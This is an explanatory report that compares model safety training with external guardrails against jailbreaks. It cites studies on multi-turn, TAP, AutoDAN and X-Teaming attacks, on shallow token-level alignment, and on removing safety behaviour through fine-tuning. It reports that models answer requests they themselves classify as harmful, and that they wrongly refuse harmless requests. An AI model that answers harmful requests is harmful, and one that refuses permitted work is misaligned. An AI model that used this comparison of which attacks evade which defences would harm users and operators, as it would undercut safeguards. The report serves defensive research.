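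Qi and colleagues gave another explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They found that safety training mostly changed the first few words of an answer. A model writes one token at a time, and each depends on the ones before it, so a reply that starts with "I can't help" will most likely continue as a refusal, while one that starts with "Sure, here is" will most likely go on to answer the request. Safety training had done little to make models stop halfway. An output filter doesn't have this weakness if it checks the whole answer, or checks again after every token as Anthropic's first classifiers did.

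### Reasoning before answering

These explanations come from tests of models that answered immediately. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and some developers train them to reason about safety too. OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, announced in December 2024, teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to work out how the policy applies to each request.

In principle, this could help with all three weaknesses. While reasoning, the model can decode a cipher, recognise that a story disguises a harmful request, and decide whether to refuse before it starts its answer. This resembles using a prompted judge, except that the model does the checking itself.

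The clearest figures on reasoning come from *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 commercial models. One of them, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, was tested with reasoning off and on. With reasoning on, the attack success rate fell from 34% to 24% for single-prompt attacks and from 88% to 43% for multi-turn attacks. The tests were otherwise identical, so reasoning probably caused most of the drop. But this comparison measures the effect of a setting on one model, so it provides little evidence about how well deliberative alignment or similar training works.

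Other recent results also show progress but don't isolate its cause. GPT-6 Astra refused far more cyber jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits training for this, but training covers much more than reasoning. FAR.AI and AISI tested whole systems, so classifiers may explain part of the resistance they measured.

### Long conversations with commercial models

Conley and Chang of Cisco tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and roughly 470 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could respond to refusals. The table shows the attack success rates for seven of the 15.

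| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 resisted almost all single-prompt attacks, but multi-turn attacks succeeded several times as often. Safety training therefore has some of the same trouble with conversations as filters that check one message at a time, even though the model has the whole conversation in its context. Larger models weren't always safer than smaller ones in the same family. Multi-turn attacks succeeded about twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on the smaller Mini and Nano versions, which each had a rate of around 12%.

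Attack success depended far more on the model than on the tactic. The average success rate across models ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play. For each of the five tactics, success rates against the most and least resistant models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

Nova Micro and Nova 2 Lite resisted multi-turn attacks much better than single-prompt attacks. This is odd, because an attacker in a conversation can do everything a single prompt can and more. The difference probably arose because the two tests covered different subjects. Single prompts succeeded most often at eliciting hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn test included subjects such as murder, bomb threats and revealing the model's hidden instructions. The difference between the two columns therefore doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone.

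Conley and Chang also chose many prompts because they were known to work, so the rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. They describe the results as showing how the models behave without content filters. But outsiders can't switch off classifiers that developers run on their own servers, so filters may have stopped some attacks on Claude or GPT. The 15 models don't include newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

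An earlier Cisco study of eight open models had similar results, with multi-turn attack success reaching 92.8% on Mistral Large 2. Cisco concludes from the two studies that protection has to move outside the model, to guardrails, monitoring and other external measures. The tests don't support that conclusion, because they measured how often models fail without showing that a guardrail would catch the failures. Cisco also sells a guardrail product. In the Llama-3 experiment, even the best guardrail had no noticeable effect on X-Teaming's conversations. A company worried about long conversations might gain more by switching from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Opus 4.5 than by adding a filter that reads one exchange at a time, though nobody has tested both options on the same attacks.

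### A better model or a guardrail

Two studies allow a rough comparison for attacks that mostly use single prompts. Xin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, open models of similar size but very different resistance to jailbreaks. Without a filter, the TAP attack succeeded on 31% of attempts against Llama 3.1 and 98% against Mistral.

The last two columns give the possible range of success rates behind each filter, calculated with the formula used earlier for GPT-4o. "Llama Guard" refers to the original version.

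| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, no filter | Mistral-7B, no filter | Mistral-7B with OpenAI's endpoint | Mistral-7B with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 31% | 98% | 26–28% | 6–8% |
| PAIR | 16% | 94% | 12–18% | 3–9% |
| AutoDAN | 6% | 98% | 35–37% | 11–13% |
| Adaptive | 38% | 99% | 0% | 0% |

Mistral with Llama Guard gave fewer harmful answers than unfiltered Llama 3.1 on three of the four attacks. With OpenAI's endpoint, Mistral did about as well as unfiltered Llama 3.1 on TAP and PAIR. Unfiltered Llama 3.1 did better than filtered Mistral on AutoDAN, but AutoDAN optimises the prompt against each model separately, so the two models faced different prompts.

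Wang and colleagues repeated their guardrail experiment on Vicuna-13B, a 2023 model with weaker safety training than Llama-3-8B. The rates of harmful answers below are averages over the nine attack sets, with each guardrail checking prompts.

| Guardrail | Vicuna-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard | 50.6% | 22.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 34.3% | 16.3% |
| WildGuard | 18.5% | 14.3% |
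| GuardReasoner | 15.6% | 13.5% |

(The published average for unguarded Vicuna is 64.9%, but the nine published results average 62.3%.)

With GuardReasoner, Vicuna gave fewer harmful answers than Llama-3 did without a guardrail. Five of the 13 guardrail set-ups achieved this, but neither of the two that used Llama Guard did. A good guardrail can therefore make up for weak safety training on these attacks, but a poor one leaves a company much worse off than choosing the safer model would have.

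Combining the better model, Llama-3, with the best guardrail, GuardReasoner, gave the lowest attack success rate, but Vicuna's rate behind the same guardrail was only two points higher. Most of the remaining successful attacks came from the X-Teaming set, which defeated every combination in the table. Excluding X-Teaming, the rates behind GuardReasoner were 5.8% for Vicuna and 3.6% for Llama-3.

The difference between the models doesn't measure safety training alone, because they also differ in size, age, training data and ability. Since only answers with the top harm score counted as successes, a less capable model can appear safer. Vicuna's 25% on the Bengali prompts, for example, might have been higher if it were better at Bengali. Only three of the nine sets compare the models on identical prompts, because the other six used prompts made for each model or generated during the attack.

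On those three sets, the advantage of the better-trained model varied widely. The hand-written jailbreaks worked 47% of the time on Vicuna and 8% on Llama-3, and the Bengali prompts worked 25% and 4% of the time. But ActorAttack's multi-turn prompts worked 24% of the time on Vicuna and 23% on Llama-3, so Llama-3's safety training hardly helped against them.

Companies rarely choose a model for its safety alone. They may choose one with weaker safety training because it is cheaper, because it is better at the task, or because they have to run the model on their own hardware. A good guardrail then recovers much of the lost protection. When two models are equally suitable, the one with better safety training is the safer choice, because its advantage doesn't depend on finding a guardrail that works.

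### Attacks that defeat both

Suppose a model answers ten out of 100 attacks and a filter misses ten of them. If the failures are unrelated, about one attack gets past both, but if the filter misses the same ten that the model answers, all ten still succeed.

The hand-written jailbreaks are one of three sets in which each model received the same prompts. Llama Guard blocked 437 of these 1,000 jailbreaks, regardless of which model it protected. The blocks reduced harmful answers from 474 to 194 with Vicuna, a drop of 280, but only from 78 to 62 with Llama-3, a drop of 16.

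The table gives the share of prompts that each filter blocked, first among all prompts and then among those that worked on each model. The calculations assume that a model answers a prompt the same way with and without a filter.

| Prompts | Filter | All prompts | Worked on Vicuna | Worked on Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Llama Guard | 44% | 59% | 21% |
| Hand-written | WildGuard | 97% | 99% | 95% |
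| Bengali | GuardReasoner | 65% | 78% | 36% |
| Multi-turn (ActorAttack) | GuardReasoner | 26% | 40% | 37% |

With Vicuna, every filter did better on the prompts that jailbroke the model than on the full set. With Llama-3, Llama Guard and GuardReasoner did much worse on the successful hand-written and Bengali prompts, but GuardReasoner did better on the successful multi-turn ones. The overlap found earlier between filters and safety training therefore depends on the model. Many crude jailbreaks that filters detect easily work on Vicuna. Llama-3 already refuses most of those, and the few jailbreaks that still work on it are also harder for filters to detect. The Bengali figure for Llama-3 is uncertain because only 14 of the 315 prompts worked on it.

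Results on weak models are therefore a poor guide to how a guardrail will perform around a strong one. Vendors who demonstrate a filter on an old open model may be reporting a real reduction in successful jailbreaks that a customer with a current commercial model won't get.

X-Teaming is the clearest example of an attack that gets past both safety training and guardrails. It succeeded 96% of the time on Vicuna and 91% on Llama-3 without a guardrail, and 94% and 92% with GuardReasoner. Some commercial models had low multi-turn attack success rates in Cisco's tests, which suggests that training can protect better than it did in these two models, but Cisco's attacks were different and possibly easier.

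Guardrails that read the model's internal state can also fail because the model's safety training is weak. GradSafe, which looks for typical patterns in the model's gradients, let through 64% of the attempts on Llama-3 and 99.5% on Vicuna. With GradientCuff, the rate of harmful answers was 14.8% on Llama-3 and 41.1% on Vicuna, and the method lost its advantage against X-Teaming. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the methods rely on the guarded model's own alignment. Such guardrails therefore help least with weakly trained models, which need them most. GuardReasoner, which reads only text, worked well with both models.

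Training a defence into the model also gave no lasting protection against adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a defence against prompt injection.

### Answering requests that the model calls harmful

Models sometimes answer requests that they can recognise as harmful, so using the same model as a judge could catch some requests that it would otherwise answer. Mariaccia and colleagues compared each model's verdict on a prompt with its response to the same prompt as a chatbot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had classed as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

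The exact shares are uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Mariaccia and colleagues put the mismatch at 30% to 50% even for the most capable models, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-4. Their chart also includes the opposite mismatch, in which a model refuses a prompt it has classed as harmless. The tests used single prompts and models from early 2025, so current models may behave more consistently.

One plausible reason for the mismatch is the conflict between goals that Wei and colleagues described. A chatbot is trained to satisfy the user as well as to refuse harmful requests, while a judge only has to output 1 or 0, without having to satisfy a user or continue a story. SelfGrader fits this explanation, since Llama-3-8B, used as a grader, could stop nearly all the fixed attacks that had worked on it as a chatbot.

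Some mismatches may not be failures. A model might class a request for an insulting joke as harmful but answer with a mild one, or class a question about a dangerous drug as harmful but give only safety advice. The judge's instruction allowed only two verdicts, while a chatbot can respond in many ways. Counting answers also doesn't show how much harm they could do.

Even so, the result is a good argument for a separate check. Mariaccia and colleagues suggest adding one around existing models, especially Mistral's and Grok, which had the largest mismatches. They say the check adds cost and delay but is worthwhile for critical uses. If a model gave harmful answers to 30 of 100 requests that it could recognise as harmful, first asking it whether each request is harmful would stop those 30 answers without a new model or any training.

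A second call to the same model can't help with harmful requests that the model fails to detect both when answering and when moderating. A filter from another developer might detect some of them because it was trained on different data. In BELLS-O, for example, Lakera Guard flagged more of the ASCII art than GPT-5.2 did, but using both would also add Lakera Guard's many false alarms.

### Updates and everyday costs

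A company can usually change a guardrail faster than a developer can change a model. It can add a new jailbreak to LangKit's list of known attacks, or rewrite the policy given to gpt-oss-safeguard, without changing the model being protected. Changing safety training means altering weights that the model also uses to write code and answer medical questions, so the developer has to check that these abilities haven't got worse. A company that rents the model can only report the problem to the developer and wait for the safety training to be changed.

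When a developer improves a model's safety training, every product that uses the new version benefits, while an improved guardrail such as Llama Guard helps only the companies that install it. Fast guardrail updates also tend to target the latest known attack, and an adaptive attacker can change that attack again.

Safety training can preserve more useful content than guardrails because a model can answer part of a request, while most guardrails can only release or block the whole answer. For example, if a novelist asks how a character might poison someone, a well-trained model can describe the symptoms and the investigation but leave out the dose.

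But models also refuse harmless requests, and a guardrail can't undo a refusal. If a model wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests and a filter wrongly blocks 5%, between 5% and 10% will go unanswered, depending on how much the mistakes overlap. An operator can loosen its own filter but has little control over a rented model's refusals, as the Azure customer with the medical booking system found.

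Guardrails also take time. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, most added no more than about half a second. GuardReasoner added the most when it checked prompts, because it writes out its reasoning first. Some input filters made the system faster under attack, since the model didn't have to answer blocked prompts. An output filter normally waits until the model has finished its answer. A refusal learned in training needs no extra check, but a model that reasons before every answer also takes longer and costs more to run.

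### Removing either protection

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the guardrail. Safety training is part of the weights, so removing it takes some work, but sometimes not much. TechRadar's *Microsoft researchers crack AI guardrails with a single prompt* reports that Microsoft researchers found in February 2026 that fine-tuning with one prompt could shift a model's safety behaviour.

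Neither guardrails nor safety training therefore does much to stop a determined person who has the weights. Both work better when the model stays on a company's servers, where users can send text but can't change the system. Even then, they protect only that service, and an attacker can switch to an uncensored model, as one hacker in the Talos logs did.

Companies can also weaken safety training by accident when they fine-tune an open model on their own documents or support conversations, as many do to make it better at a particular job. According to TechRadar, the Microsoft researchers warn that small amounts of data can change safety behaviour without making the model less useful, so ordinary quality tests may not reveal the change. They recommend testing safety alongside quality.

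A text-based guardrail is still useful after the chatbot is fine-tuned, because fine-tuning the chatbot doesn't change the guardrail's weights. It may even become more useful, since a model that has lost some of its refusals will answer more of the crude requests that filters easily recognise. A guardrail that reads the model's internals may need recalibrating, because fine-tuning can change the signals it relies on.
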